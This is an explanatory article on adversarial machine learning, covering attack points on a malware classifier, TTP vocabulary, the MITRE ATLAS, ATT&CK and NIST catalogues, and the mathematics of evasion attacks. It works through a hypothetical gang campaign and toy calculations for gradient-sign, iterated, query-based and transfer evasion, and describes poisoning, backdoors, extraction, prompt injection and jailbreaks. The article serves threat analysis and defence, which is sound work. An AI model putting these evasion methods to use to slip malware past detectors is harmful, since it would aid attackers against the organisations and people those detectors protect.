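# Adversarial machine learning tactics, techniques and procedures, and how attack campaigns are planned with them

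## What is attacked in a learning system, and what tactics, techniques and procedures are

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. A learning system finds patterns in a large set of examples and applies them to new cases, rather than following rules written by a programmer. Someone who can influence the examples, or find cases where the patterns mislead, can therefore make the system go wrong without breaking into a computer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of these systems. It also notes that cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, while nobody has comparable proofs for widely used learning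 algorithms, and that there is little evidence for most defences beyond the fact that they seem to work.

Security practitioners describe attacks by their tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). Roughly, a tactic is what the attacker is after at one stage, a technique is the general method, and a procedure is exactly how someone carried out that method in one case. Practitioners took the phrase from the military and used it for ordinary computer networks well before they applied it to AI.

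### A malware classifier and where an attacker can touch it

Suppose a security company wants a program that decides whether a file is malware. The company collects files, some from customers and some from public collections, and labels each one malicious or harmless. It converts every file into a list of numbers, called features, that record measurable properties such as the file's size. Then comes training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model's verdicts agree with the labels as closely as possible. Write *x*ᵢ for the features of the *i*-th file, *y*ᵢ for its label (1 for malicious, 0 for harmless) and *f*_θ for the model with parameters θ. Training on *n* files looks for the θ that minimises

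(1/*n*) Σᵢ *L*(*f*_θ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where the loss *L* is large when verdict and label disagree.

The company saves θ in a model file, tests the model on files held back from training, and ships the model to customers. θ then stays fixed until the next round of training. A customer's computer supplies the features *x* of a new file, and the model returns a score *f*_θ(*x*), say 0.93. The software around the model quarantines any file that scores above 0.5.

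An attacker can touch this arrangement in five places.

| Point of attack | In the malware classifier | What an attacker might do there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The collected files and their labels | Slip misleading files into a public collection that the company uses |
| Model file | The saved parameters θ | Alter or replace them before the product ships |
| Input | A new file, with features *x* | Change the file so that the model misjudges it |
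| Output | The score or verdict | Gather many answers and work out how the model decides |
| Surrounding software | Feature extraction, code libraries, servers, the quarantine program | Steal a password, exploit a bug, switch the quarantine off |

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacker capabilities slightly differently, listing six: control of the training data, the model, the inputs at the time of use, and the source code; the ability to query the model; and "label limit". The last is really a restriction, since it concerns whether the attacker also controls the labels on the training examples. It matters in practice for the malware company, because an outsider may well get a file into a public collection, but the company's own analysts may decide its label.

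The catalogues differ on the last row of the table. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform around a model to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. Schröer, Pajola and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting AI for Attacks*, warn against confusing an AI model with an AI system. Their example is ChatGPT, a large piece of software with input processing and safety checks around a language model. Excluding platform attacks keeps NIST's taxonomy tidy, but attackers can still use them. Anyone who can steal an administrator's password and copy the model file does not need clever queries. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacker behaviour against AI systems from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, accordingly includes password theft and movement between machines on a network.

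Malware detection is a natural example because security tools were early targets. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks targeted a computer worm signature generator in 2006 and spam filters in 2008. Researchers have since demonstrated both poisoning and evasion attacks on malware classifiers.

### Four attacks, and what attackers want and know

Evasion means changing an input *x* so that a trained model gives a wrong output, while leaving the model's parameters θ alone. Poisoning means changing θ, usually through the training pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. Extraction means querying a model and using its answers to infer something about θ, its behaviour or its training data, without changing any of them.

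Prompt injection means placing text in a language model's input that the model follows as an instruction, against the operator's or user's intent. The malware classifier is immune to it because it takes in a list of numbers and does not follow instructions. Schröer and colleagues make the same point about older spam detectors and image classifiers. But if the company adds a language model that summarizes suspicious files for its analysts, text hidden in a file could steer the summary.

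Security specialists traditionally classify the harm from an attack as a loss of integrity, availability or confidentiality. An attacker violates a classifier's integrity by getting it to give wrong answers that benefit him, such as labelling his malware harmless. He violates its availability by denying other people timely and reliable use of it, for instance by poisoning the training data so badly that customers switch the product off, or by sending inputs that take the model very long to process. Confidentiality is lost when the model's parameters or training data leak. Vassilev and colleagues call this "privacy", as is usual in the field, although the category includes the theft of a company's model as well as the exposure of personal records. For generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, they add misuse, which means getting round the restrictions that a developer has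 put on a model's outputs.

The same kind of attack can serve different goals. Poisoning can attack a model's availability by ruining it for everyone. It can also attack the model's integrity by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the model still works normally for nearly all users.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Few outsiders know this much, and Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system and its defences against the worst possible attacker. In a black-box attack, the attacker can query the model but knows little or nothing else about it. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when a rival who has read the malware company's technical papers might know which features the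 classifier uses but not the value of θ.

An attacker's knowledge can grow during an attack. Schröer and colleagues describe researchers who had only black-box access to a malware detector from the security company Kaspersky. The researchers queried it for verdicts, used the answers to build a proxy model (a stand-in on which an attacker prepares an attack offline), and then developed malware to evade the original. Extraction was a means to evasion in this case, and Vassilev and colleagues think that stealing a model is often a step toward some other attack. A list of attack types cannot record how one attack leads to another.

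### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

"AI attack" can mean an attack on an AI system or an attack that someone carries out with one. Schröer and colleagues call the first "Adversarial AI" and the second "Offensive AI", and they found that academic papers and newspapers both conflate the two. Criminals who use a language model to write a convincing email, then attach ordinary malware to it, are using offensive AI against a person. Reworking the malware until a classifier no longer flags it is adversarial AI, which criminals can do without using AI themselves.

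The categories overlap. Schröer and colleagues mention MalGAN, a learning system that generates malware likely to get past detectors, so AI is both the tool and the target. Deepfakes (synthetic images, video or voices) may or may not target AI. A cloned voice that deceives a bank clerk uses AI only as a tool, whereas *Evade AI Model*, an entry in MITRE's ATLAS, covers deepfakes that fool the model behind a biometric login. A company that attacks its own classifier to find weak spots is also doing adversarial machine learning, so the adversary need not be a criminal.

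The two kinds of attack need different defences. Better training for bank clerks does not protect a biometric login, and a statistic on "AI attacks" that combines the two is hard to use in defending against either.

### Tactics, techniques and procedures

The phrase *tactics, techniques, and procedures* came into common use in the US Army in the 1980s, according to N2K CyberWire's dictionary entry for it. The Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) defines tactics as "the employment and ordered arrangement of forces in relation to each other". Its example is a movement to contact, in which a security force advances along with the main body. Techniques are non-prescriptive ways of performing a task, such as bounding overwatch, where one part of a unit moves while another stands ready to cover it. Procedures are detailed steps that soldiers complete the same way every time, such as the nine-line radio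 message used to request a medical evacuation.

People with military experience brought these terms into computer security in the 2000s. In 2013 MITRE started ATT&CK, a catalogue of observed attacker behaviour against ordinary computer systems. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* on ATT&CK defines a tactic as the attacker's goal in performing an action (the "why"), a technique as "how" the attacker reaches that goal, and a procedure as the specific implementation of the technique.

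Two of the words changed meaning between the Army and ATT&CK. An Army procedure is an order to one's own side, while a procedure in ATT&CK is a record of what an opponent did. In *Just what are “tactics”?*, a 2020 essay reposted by Vulners, the security writer Richard Bejtlich objects to the change in "tactic". He argues that tactics are the methods by which leaders reach goals, in war as in business and ice hockey, and that only MITRE uses the word for the goals themselves. He suspects that MITRE wanted to keep the familiar abbreviation "TTP", since nobody in the trade would recognise "GTP". He concedes that the unusual usage does little harm to the content of ATT&CK. But it does confuse newcomers, and Bejtlich is right that this is a flaw in something MITRE offers as a common language.

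The security definitions also differ, less obviously, on what a tactic is. NIST's glossary entry *Tactics Techniques and Procedures* defines the three terms as levels of detail in a description of an actor's behaviour, with tactics the least detailed. MITRE defines a tactic as the reason for an action. The difference matters when one technique serves several ends. Evading an AI model can get malware past a detector, or it can get an intruder through a face-recognition login and into a system for the first time. Both cases use the same technique for different tactics. MITRE's definition fits such cases better, and the catalogues of attacks on AI follow it.

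A hypothetical attack on the malware classifier illustrates the levels. A gang wants to steal billing records from a hospital whose computers run the product.

- **Tactic:** the gang's goal at this stage is to keep security software from noticing its program. ATLAS calls this Defense Evasion.
- **Technique:** evasion, that is, changing the program so that the model misjudges it.
- **Procedure:** over nine days in March the gang sent 4,000 test files to a trial copy of the product, trained a proxy model on the verdicts, and reworked its own program until the proxy scored it 0.2. It then delivered that version to the hospital, where the real classifier gave it 0.4 and let it through.

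This procedure includes more than one technique, because building the proxy was itself a technique. MITRE allows this because a procedure is something that actually happened, and real attacks often combine several techniques.

A campaign is a set of attack activities over a period that share targets and an objective. If the gang goes on to attack four hospitals between March and June, each time to steal billing records, those attacks form one campaign. It would include finding out which security product each hospital runs (the tactic is Reconnaissance), getting past the classifier (Defense Evasion), stealing passwords (Credential Access) and copying the records out (Exfiltration).

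Security catalogues mostly class evasion, extraction and poisoning as techniques, or families of techniques, though people who write about machine learning often call them "tactics". Version 2026.07 of MITRE's ATLAS has sixteen tactics, nearly all worded as something the adversary is trying to do, and none of them is poisoning. It lists poisoning a model and crafting adversarial data as techniques under a tactic called AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on the target model. Poisoned training data also appears under Persistence, the goal of keeping a foothold in a system. The word "evasion" is easy to misread, because the tactic Defense Evasion is a goal that an attacker may reach without fooling any model, and evasion in the machine-learning sense is one way of reaching it. AI Attack Staging fits awkwardly among the tactics, because preparation is closer to a phase of work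 than to a goal.

### Who uses the vocabulary

Military planners use the terms in their original sense, to arrange what their own forces will do. The U.S. Army values a shared vocabulary because it makes orders shorter and clearer. It also warns that a force that always uses the same tools becomes predictable and gives the enemy useful insights.

Threat-intelligence analysts rely on that predictability. They collect reports of attacks and look for recurring behaviour so that an organisation can prepare for the next attempt. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that attacks on AI do not fit the analysts' existing categories, and they recommend ATLAS as a source on how attackers behave.

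Red teams, groups with permission to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses, use the same records to pick a technique that real attackers use, then work out their own procedure for it. The technique is usually the most important level for both red teams and defenders. SpecterOps' *What's in a name?* (2017), a post from a security company, gives an example from ordinary networks. A defender who blocks one remote-administration tool has stopped only one procedure, because the attacker can reach the same shared folders with another tool. The hospital would make the same mistake if it blocked the exact file that the gang sent. The gang could produce another version in an afternoon, and the classifier would still have the same weakness.

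Defenders use the tactics as a checklist. If the hospital has spent its whole security budget on keeping intruders out, its defenders can see from the list that they have no way to detect an intruder who is already inside and collecting passwords.

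## How attacks are recorded in shared catalogues

Defenders need common names for attacks so that they can compare the ones they see with those seen by others. Most names for attacks on AI come from MITRE's ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy, while ATT&CK supplies names for what attackers do on the computers around the model. The catalogues overlap, and the same word can mean different things in each.

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a website and as a structured text file that software can read. Version 2026.07, from July 2026, contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques (narrower versions of a technique).

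### The sixteen tactics of ATLAS

Fourteen of the tactics link to a tactic in ATT&CK. The two in bold have no counterpart there, because they concern the AI model itself.

| Tactic | What the adversary is trying to do | Linked ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning the attack | TA0043 |
| Resource Development | Obtain accounts, hardware, data or tools | TA0042 |
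| Initial Access | Get a first foothold in the AI system | TA0001 |
| **AI Model Access** | Get some level of access to the model | None |
| Execution | Run malicious code hidden in AI files or software | TA0002 |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold through restarts and password changes | TA0003 |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions | TA0004 |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection by AI-enabled security software | TA0005 |
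| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | TA0006 |
| Discovery | Learn what the AI environment contains, from inside | TA0007 |
| Lateral Movement | Move from one part of that environment to another | TA0008 |
| Collection | Gather models, datasets and other useful information | TA0009 |
| **AI Attack Staging** | Prepare an attack that suits the target model | None |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems and direct them | TA0011 |
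| Exfiltration | Get stolen models or information out | TA0010 |
| Impact | Manipulate, disrupt or destroy AI systems and data, or erode trust in them | TA0040 |

The AI Model Access tactic includes actions that would hardly count as an attack on an ordinary network. For example, a gang that gets a trial copy of the malware classifier can collect and study its verdicts without breaking into anything. The tactic ranges from such customer access to complete knowledge of the model's parameters. It also includes access through the physical environment, since someone who can put an object in front of a camera can influence the model that interprets the picture.

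Attackers can do some AI Attack Staging, such as training a proxy model, on their own computers, which MITRE warns is difficult to mitigate. The hospital cannot detect a proxy model on the gang's server.

Real attackers skip tactics, repeat them and change their order, so the table is not a timetable.

### What a technique record contains

Here is the record for AI Service Proxies, businesses that resell access to commercial AI models.

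| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0008.005 | T0008 is the parent technique, Acquire Infrastructure, and .005 is this sub-technique |
| Description | Attackers use resold access to query models on a large scale, among other things | Explains the method and links to related techniques |
| References | Articles by the AI company Anthropic and the security company Sysdig | Support the description |
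| Dates | Created 30 March 2026, modified 27 May 2026 | Help users find what has changed |
| Platforms | Enterprise | The kind of system to which the technique applies |
| ATT&CK reference | T1583.007 | A related entry in ATT&CK |
| Maturity | Realized | The level of evidence that the technique works |
| UUID | A long string unique to the record | Lets software follow the record if its name or number changes |

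A parent technique can be very broad. Acquire Infrastructure, for example, has six sub-techniques, including renting computing power and making T-shirts printed with patterns that confuse a camera.

The record has no field for a tactic, which suits techniques that serve several tactics. For instance, MITRE explains that an attacker may jailbreak a language model (get it to ignore its safety restrictions) for Defense Evasion, Privilege Escalation or Command and Control.

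The platform field in ATLAS has four possible values, and a technique can have more than one: Predictive AI (models that classify or score things), Generative AI, Agentic AI and Enterprise (ordinary company IT). Although ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI, 32 of its 101 techniques apply to Enterprise alone. Another 12 apply to Agentic AI alone, and only three to Predictive AI alone: Craft Adversarial Data, Evade AI Model and Discover AI Model Ontology (finding out what categories a model can recognise). Fooling classifiers takes up very little of ATLAS, although researchers have studied it extensively.

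Twenty-eight of the 101 techniques link to ATT&CK, but the links are worth checking before use. MITRE gives T1583.007 for both AI Service Proxies and Serverless, which means renting small cloud programs that run on demand, although these are quite different things to acquire. It also gives T1211 both for exploiting a software bug to steal credentials and for exploiting one to get past defences. A technique without a link may still have an equivalent in ATT&CK. User Execution, which includes tricking someone into opening a malicious file, has no link, although its sub-technique Malicious Link points to T1204. A company that feeds the file straight into its detection software will import these faults.

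### What the maturity ratings mean

MITRE added the maturity field in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define it as "the level of evidence behind the technique's use", with three possible ratings:

- **Feasible:** somebody has shown that the technique works "in a research or academic setting".
- **Demonstrated:** the technique has proved effective "in a red team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system".
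- **Realized:** a threat actor has used the technique in a real-world incident that targeted an AI-enabled system.

In the July 2026 file, MITRE rates 45 techniques realized, 51 demonstrated and 5 feasible. The ratings cover whether somebody has used a technique, and where, but not how often it is used or how much damage it does. A technique that one gang used once therefore gets the same rating as one that criminals use every day.

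Some ratings seem inconsistent with the definitions. MITRE rates Deepfake-Assisted Phishing, in which fraudsters imitate a trusted person's face or voice, as only feasible. Yet the description says that adversaries have used deepfakes to impersonate executives, and the references include an alleged $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup. A reader who took "feasible" to mean "so far only in a laboratory" would therefore be wrong about deepfake fraud. The rating may be out of date. The fact that the fraudsters deceived people rather than an AI-enabled system doesn't seem to explain it, because MITRE rates the parent technique, Phishing, as realized, and phishing also deceives people.

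A parent technique can also have a higher rating than most of its sub-techniques. Exfiltration via AI Inference API, getting private information out of a model by querying it, is rated realized. Its sub-technique Extract AI Model, copying a model by collecting its answers, is also rated realized. The other two sub-techniques are rated only feasible: working out whether a particular record was in the training data, and reconstructing the training data from the model's confidence scores. A hospital worried that its model might leak patient records should therefore check the sub-techniques' ratings.

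### How a case study combines the records

An ATLAS case study records one incident or exercise as an ordered list of procedure steps. For example, AML.CS0030 covers "LLM jacking". According to MITRE, criminals in these attacks break into victims' AI service accounts and resell the access through proxy services.

The invented attack on the hospital can serve as a short example. With the names in the July 2026 file, a case study might look like this:

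| Step | Tactic | Technique | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI Model Access | AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047) | The gang ran 4,000 files through a trial copy of the classifier over nine days |
| 2 | AI Attack Staging | Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001) | It trained a proxy model on the verdicts |
| 3 | AI Attack Staging | Black-Box Transfer (AML.T0043.002) | It reworked its program until the proxy scored it 0.2 |
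| 4 | Defense Evasion | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | The hospital's classifier scored the program 0.4 and let it through |
| 5 | Credential Access | Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055) | The gang found a password in a text file |
| 6 | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) | It copied the billing records to its own server |

The technique column lets an analyst search for other cases that used the same method. The procedure column contains the details a defender might act on. If the security company knows that the gang needed 4,000 verdicts, it can consider limiting how many files a trial customer may submit.

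The hospital could not write this record by itself, because the first three steps happened elsewhere and its logs would cover only the last three. A red team that had carried out the same attack as an exercise could list all six from its notes. Case studies of exercises are therefore likely to be more complete than those of crimes, especially about how the attack was prepared.

### How ATLAS grew

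ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a name MITRE's code repository still used years later. The website launched as ATLAS in June 2021. The first version had 13 case studies, and 14 of its 16 tactics came from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). By version 5.0.0, in September 2025, ATLAS had 33 case studies.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 |
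| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 |
| July 2026 (2026.07) | 16 | 101 | 77 |

The catalogue had 16 tactics in both 2021 and 2026, but the totals are not strictly comparable because the list changed in between. In the July 2026 file, only the two tactics specific to AI date from 2021. Ten others date from January 2022, and the most recent, Lateral Movement, dates from October 2025. MITRE apparently dropped the tactics it had imported from ATT&CK and wrote its own versions over the next four years.

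The technique totals count only current entries. Identifiers in the 2026 file run from AML.T0000 to AML.T0115, a range of 116, but 15 numbers are missing, presumably because MITRE removed or merged those entries. MITRE also renames techniques, so a search for an old name may miss the current record. For example, "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in September 2025.

People also count different things as techniques. In version 5.0.0, MITRE added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques, most of them about AI agents, developed with the security company Zenity. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from another security company, attributes 14 new techniques to the collaboration. It gives a total of 84 techniques for version 5.1.0, from November 2025. An unofficial page, *MITRE ATLAS*, gives the same total for version 5.4.0, from February 2026, along with 42 case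 studies. But 12 of the techniques in the July file have creation dates between 25 November 2025 and 30 January 2026. Unless MITRE removed as many techniques as it added, one of the two totals is wrong, and the figure of 42 case studies may also be unreliable.

Much of ATLAS's recent growth came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 with companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit the project with helping to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The project team also moved ATLAS to monthly releases and introduced a faster way to analyse new incidents. When large companies assign staff to a catalogue, it will grow even if attackers do nothing new. The rise from 66 techniques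 to 101 in ten months is therefore poor evidence that attacks increased by half.

Monthly releases let defenders learn of new methods sooner, but the faster pace may have made the records less accurate. A record that MITRE added in June 2026 cites AML.T0103 for the theft of browser cookies, but that number belongs to Deploy AI Agent. The correct number is AML.T0113. If the monthly schedule held, more releases should have followed from August 2026 onwards, so readers who need current totals can count the entries in the live file.

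### NIST's taxonomy and the draft that will replace it

ATLAS organises attacks by what the attacker is trying to do at each step. NIST organises them by the kind of learning system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In NIST's terms, the attack on the hospital's classifier is an evasion attack on the integrity of a deployed predictive model, by someone who could query the model but not see inside it. That description doesn't cover stolen passwords or billing records, but it helps a researcher find defences that others have tested under similar conditions.

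NIST (2019) published its first draft taxonomy in October 2019 and replaced it with a new draft in 2023. Vassilev and colleagues published the current final edition, AI 100-2 E2025, in March 2025.

On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of the next edition under a new number, SP 2400-102 E2026. The public can comment until 18 December 2026. In an email announcing the draft, NIST (2026) says it focuses on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" and their mitigations, and mentions a new index of attacks on agents. ATLAS has also shifted towards agentic systems since September 2025.

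"SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which usually means a machine far more capable than people, but NIST appears to be using it as a new name for AI in general. The abstract of the current edition (NIST, 2025) refers to challenges "in the life cycle of AI systems". The draft's abstract has "SI systems" in the same sentence, and the title has not changed. A reader who took "SI" literally might conclude that the draft doesn't cover spam filters or malware classifiers, though nothing in the abstract supports that. Somebody who searches NIST's publications for "AI" could also miss the draft.

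The 2025 edition is safer to cite until NIST publishes a final version, because NIST may still change the names and numbering of the attacks on agents in response to comments.

### What ATT&CK has added on AI

MITRE designed ATT&CK for attacks on ordinary computer systems, but attackers now use AI in those attacks. The security company SCYTHE points to two new techniques in version 19, from April 2026, called "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services", and to a new record of an AI-orchestrated campaign. The techniques and the record concern attacks that people carry out with AI, which Schröer and colleagues call offensive AI.

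Version 20 of MITRE's ATT&CK came out on 13 October 2026. The main change in the release notes, *Updates* (2026), is wider coverage of recent attacks. The new campaigns include attacks on American water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. MITRE also added "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" to the Enterprise part of ATT&CK, which covers company networks. These terms probably refer to attacks on AI and attacks that use AI. There cannot be many of them, because Enterprise has only five more techniques and four more sub-techniques than in April, for totals of 227 and 479, and some of the new entries may be unrelated to AI.

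ATLAS now also includes attacks that use AI. For instance, MITRE lists the technique Generate Malicious Commands and gives the example of malware from the Russian hacking group APT28 that used a language model hosted on Hugging Face. Such attacks don't clearly belong in either MITRE catalogue, so anyone compiling statistics on AI and cybercrime needs to check both and remove duplicates.

An ATT&CK entry is usually stronger evidence than an ATLAS entry that criminals or spies use a technique, because ATT&CK records observed behaviour, while ATLAS also includes techniques that only researchers or red teams have used. Filtering ATLAS for realized techniques gives a more comparable list.

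### The same attack under different names

The main kinds of attack on AI have these names in the three catalogues:

| Attack | NIST | ATLAS | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Evasion | Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) to prepare the input, Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) to use it | No linked technique; one possible goal is Stealth |
| Extraction | Privacy attacks, including model extraction | Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024) | No linked technique; one possible goal is Exfiltration |
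| Poisoning | Data poisoning and model poisoning | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | No linked technique; one possible goal is Persistence |
| Prompt injection | Prompt injection, with indirect prompt injection as a separate class | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | No linked technique; one possible goal is Initial Access |

"No linked technique" means the ATLAS record had no ATT&CK reference in July 2026. Version 20 of ATT&CK came out three months later, so some of these attacks may now have a counterpart there.

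The term **evasion** causes the most confusion. NIST's class of evasion attacks includes using a sticker to make a car misread a road sign, even though the attacker is not trying to avoid detection. In ATLAS, Evade AI Model is a technique, one step in a longer attack. Defense Evasion is a tactic that also covers deleting messages from a victim's chat history to conceal an attack. MITRE defines this tactic as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, but also applies it to bypassing a language model's own restrictions, which goes beyond the definition.

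In the April 2026 edition of *Updates* (2026), MITRE announced that it had split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The security company Positive Technologies explains in *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) that under Stealth, the security tools keep running but fail to detect the attacker. Under Defense Impairment, the attacker disrupts the tools, for instance by switching them off or deleting their logs. Stealth kept the old number, TA0005, and ATLAS's Defense Evasion still links to it, so software that follows the link will arrive at a narrower tactic with another name. The gang's disguised program fits Stealth because the hospital's classifier was working normally when it let the program in. Poisoning the classifier until it was useless would be closer to Defense Impairment.

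ATLAS lists extraction under more than one heading. Extract AI Model and Train Proxy via Replication describe the same procedure in almost the same words, but the first covers theft and the second covers preparation for another attack. MITRE rates the first as realized and the second as only demonstrated, so an analyst who looks up just one of them could misjudge how often criminals have copied a model. In Extract LLM System Prompt, the attacker obtains a developer's written instructions to a language model but learns nothing about the model's parameters.

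ATLAS also uses "poisoning" for some attacks that don't change the training data or the model's parameters. In RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) Poisoning, the attacker plants a document where a language model will look things up before answering. In AI Agent Context Poisoning, the attacker puts instructions into an agent's memory or a conversation. Both are often closer to prompt injection, because the harm comes from text the model reads. Deleting the planted text may be enough to clean up after RAG Poisoning, whereas MITRE warns that the effects of poisoned training data can persist in a model after the data is gone.

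## Evasion: changing the input so that a trained model errs

According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers had shown by 2004 that evasion worked on the simple linear models in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found a systematic method of evasion that also worked on neural networks. The resulting inputs became known as adversarial examples.

### Finding the smallest change

Write *x* for the original input, *x*′ for the changed one, and *D* for some measure of the distance between them. The attacker's problem is to

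minimise *D*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*_θ(*x*′) = the output he wants, with *x*′ in *A*(*x*).

*A*(*x*) stands for the versions of *x* that the attacker can produce. For a photograph, it might include any picture of the same size. For malware, it includes only files that still run and work as intended.

Some attackers care more about evading the model reliably than about keeping the change small. They limit the size of the change and push the model's score as far as they can within that limit. The gang attacking the hospital would probably prefer this approach, because a file that barely gets through today may be caught after the classifier's next update.

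### One step on a linear classifier

Take a toy malware classifier with three features and the score

*s*(*x*) = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5*x*₃ − 1.5.

The classifier labels a file malicious if its score is above zero. The gang's file has *x* = (1, 1, 2), so its score is 2 − 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the classifier detects it.

Suppose the gang can change each feature by at most *e*. Changing *x*ᵢ by δᵢ changes the score by *w*ᵢδᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is that feature's weight. This is as low as possible when δᵢ has size *e* and the opposite sign to *w*ᵢ, and then it equals −*e*|*w*ᵢ|. The gang should therefore lower the first and third features by *e* and raise the second by *e*:

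*s*(*x*′) = 0.5 − *e*(2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.5 − 3.5*e*.

The score reaches zero at *e* = 0.5/3.5, or about 0.143. With *e* = 0.15 the file becomes (0.85, 1.15, 1.85) and scores −0.025, so the classifier labels it harmless. No other change within the same limit lowers the score more.

How small the change looks depends on how one measures it.

| Measure of distance | Smallest change that reaches a score of zero |
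|---|---|
| Largest change to any one feature | 0.143, applied to all three |
| Straight-line distance | 0.5/√(2² + 1² + 0.5²), or about 0.218 |
| Number of features changed | One: lower *x*₁ by 0.25 |

A neural network has no single weight for each feature, but it has a gradient, which gives the slope of the loss *L* in the direction of each feature. For a small change δ, the loss rises by roughly the gradient times δ, so the gradient can do the job that the weights did above:

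*x*′ = *x* + *e* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*f*_θ(*x*), *y*)).

This is the Fast Gradient Sign Method. It uses the gradient of the loss much as training does, except that the attacker computes it with respect to the input *x* instead of the parameters θ, and adjusts *x* to increase the loss instead of adjusting θ to reduce it.

### Why many features make small changes enough

The gang had only three features to change, so it had to change each one by 0.143, which someone might notice. A colour photograph of 600 by 600 pixels has 1,080,000 features.

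Suppose a linear model has *n* features, every weight is 0.5 or −0.5, and each feature varies from one input to the next by about 1, independently of the others. Across ordinary inputs these variations largely cancel, so the score varies by only about 0.5√*n*. An attacker who changes every feature by *e* can choose the direction of each change so that they all push the score the same way, which moves it by 0.5*ne*. To match the ordinary variation, the attacker needs *e* = 1/√*n*, which is 0.1 with 100 features, 0.01 with 10,000 and 0.001 with a million.

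Real pixels are not independent and real networks are not linear, so these figures don't predict how much a particular photograph must be altered to cause an error. They do explain why an alteration too faint to see can change the model's classification. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that image models rely on patterns that predict the label but have little to do with what people see.

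### Taking many short steps

The one-step method assumes that the slope at the starting point holds all the way. On a curved model it may not. Suppose the score depends on the size of a change *d* like this:

*s*(*d*) = 0.2 − *d* + *d*²,

and the attacker can use any *d* up to 1. At *d* = 0 the slope is −1, so the one-step method goes straight to *d* = 1, where the score is 0.2 again. The attacker has used up his whole allowance for nothing. If he takes steps of 0.25 and checks the slope after each one, the score falls to 0.0125 and then to −0.05, and the input gets through.

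The iterated method does this with all the features at once. The attacker computes the gradient, takes a short step, pulls back any feature that has moved more than *e* from its original value, and repeats. The best-known version is called projected gradient descent ("projected" refers to the pulling back). Each step requires one gradient calculation, which takes little compute for anyone with a copy of the model.

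Attackers can also look for one change that makes a model err on many inputs. They go through a sample of inputs and adjust the change whenever the model still gets one right. Vassilev and colleagues report that such universal changes often work across networks with different designs, which suggests that the networks divide up their inputs in similar ways.

### Attacking a model from outside

Computing a gradient exactly requires the parameters θ, which most outsiders don't have, but they can estimate the gradient with queries. An attacker who sees scores could raise the first feature of the toy file by 0.1, watch the score go from 0.5 to 0.7, and conclude that the weight is 2. The attacker could find all three weights with four queries. Doing the same with the photograph would take more than a million queries for a single gradient, so practical methods change many features at once and estimate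 the slope from the results.

When a service returns only a verdict, the attacker can start from an input that already has the verdict he wants and move it towards the original. If he sets the toy file's first feature to 0, the classifier labels the file harmless. He then repeatedly halves the gap between 0 and 1, and after ten queries he has located the point where the verdict flips, 0.75, to within about a thousandth. He can then search along the boundary for a point closer to the original file. Vassilev and colleagues report that query attacks using recent methods typically succeed in fewer than 1,000 queries.

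Attackers can instead attack a proxy model and hope that the result transfers to the target. The proxy doesn't have to be accurate. If its three weights have the same signs as the toy classifier's, the one-step method produces the same change to the input, whatever the sizes of the weights. If only the third weight has the wrong sign, the change still lowers the real score by 2.5*e*, and the verdict flips just above *e* = 0.2 instead of 0.143. Transfer is less certain with neural networks, where it depends partly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the proxy is.

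Transfer attacks have worked on commercial services. In a 2020 exercise that MITRE includes in ATLAS, researchers at Berkeley trained a model to imitate machine translation services, found inputs that misled it, and gave the same inputs to Google Translate and Systran Translate. The services swapped particular words, produced obscenities and left out sentences.

| Route | What the attacker needs to know or see | Queries to the target |
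|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the model itself | The parameters θ | None |
| Estimating by queries | Scores or verdicts | Typically under 1,000 per input |
| Transfer from a proxy trained on similar data | The model's task and the kind of data it uses | None, or a few to check the result |
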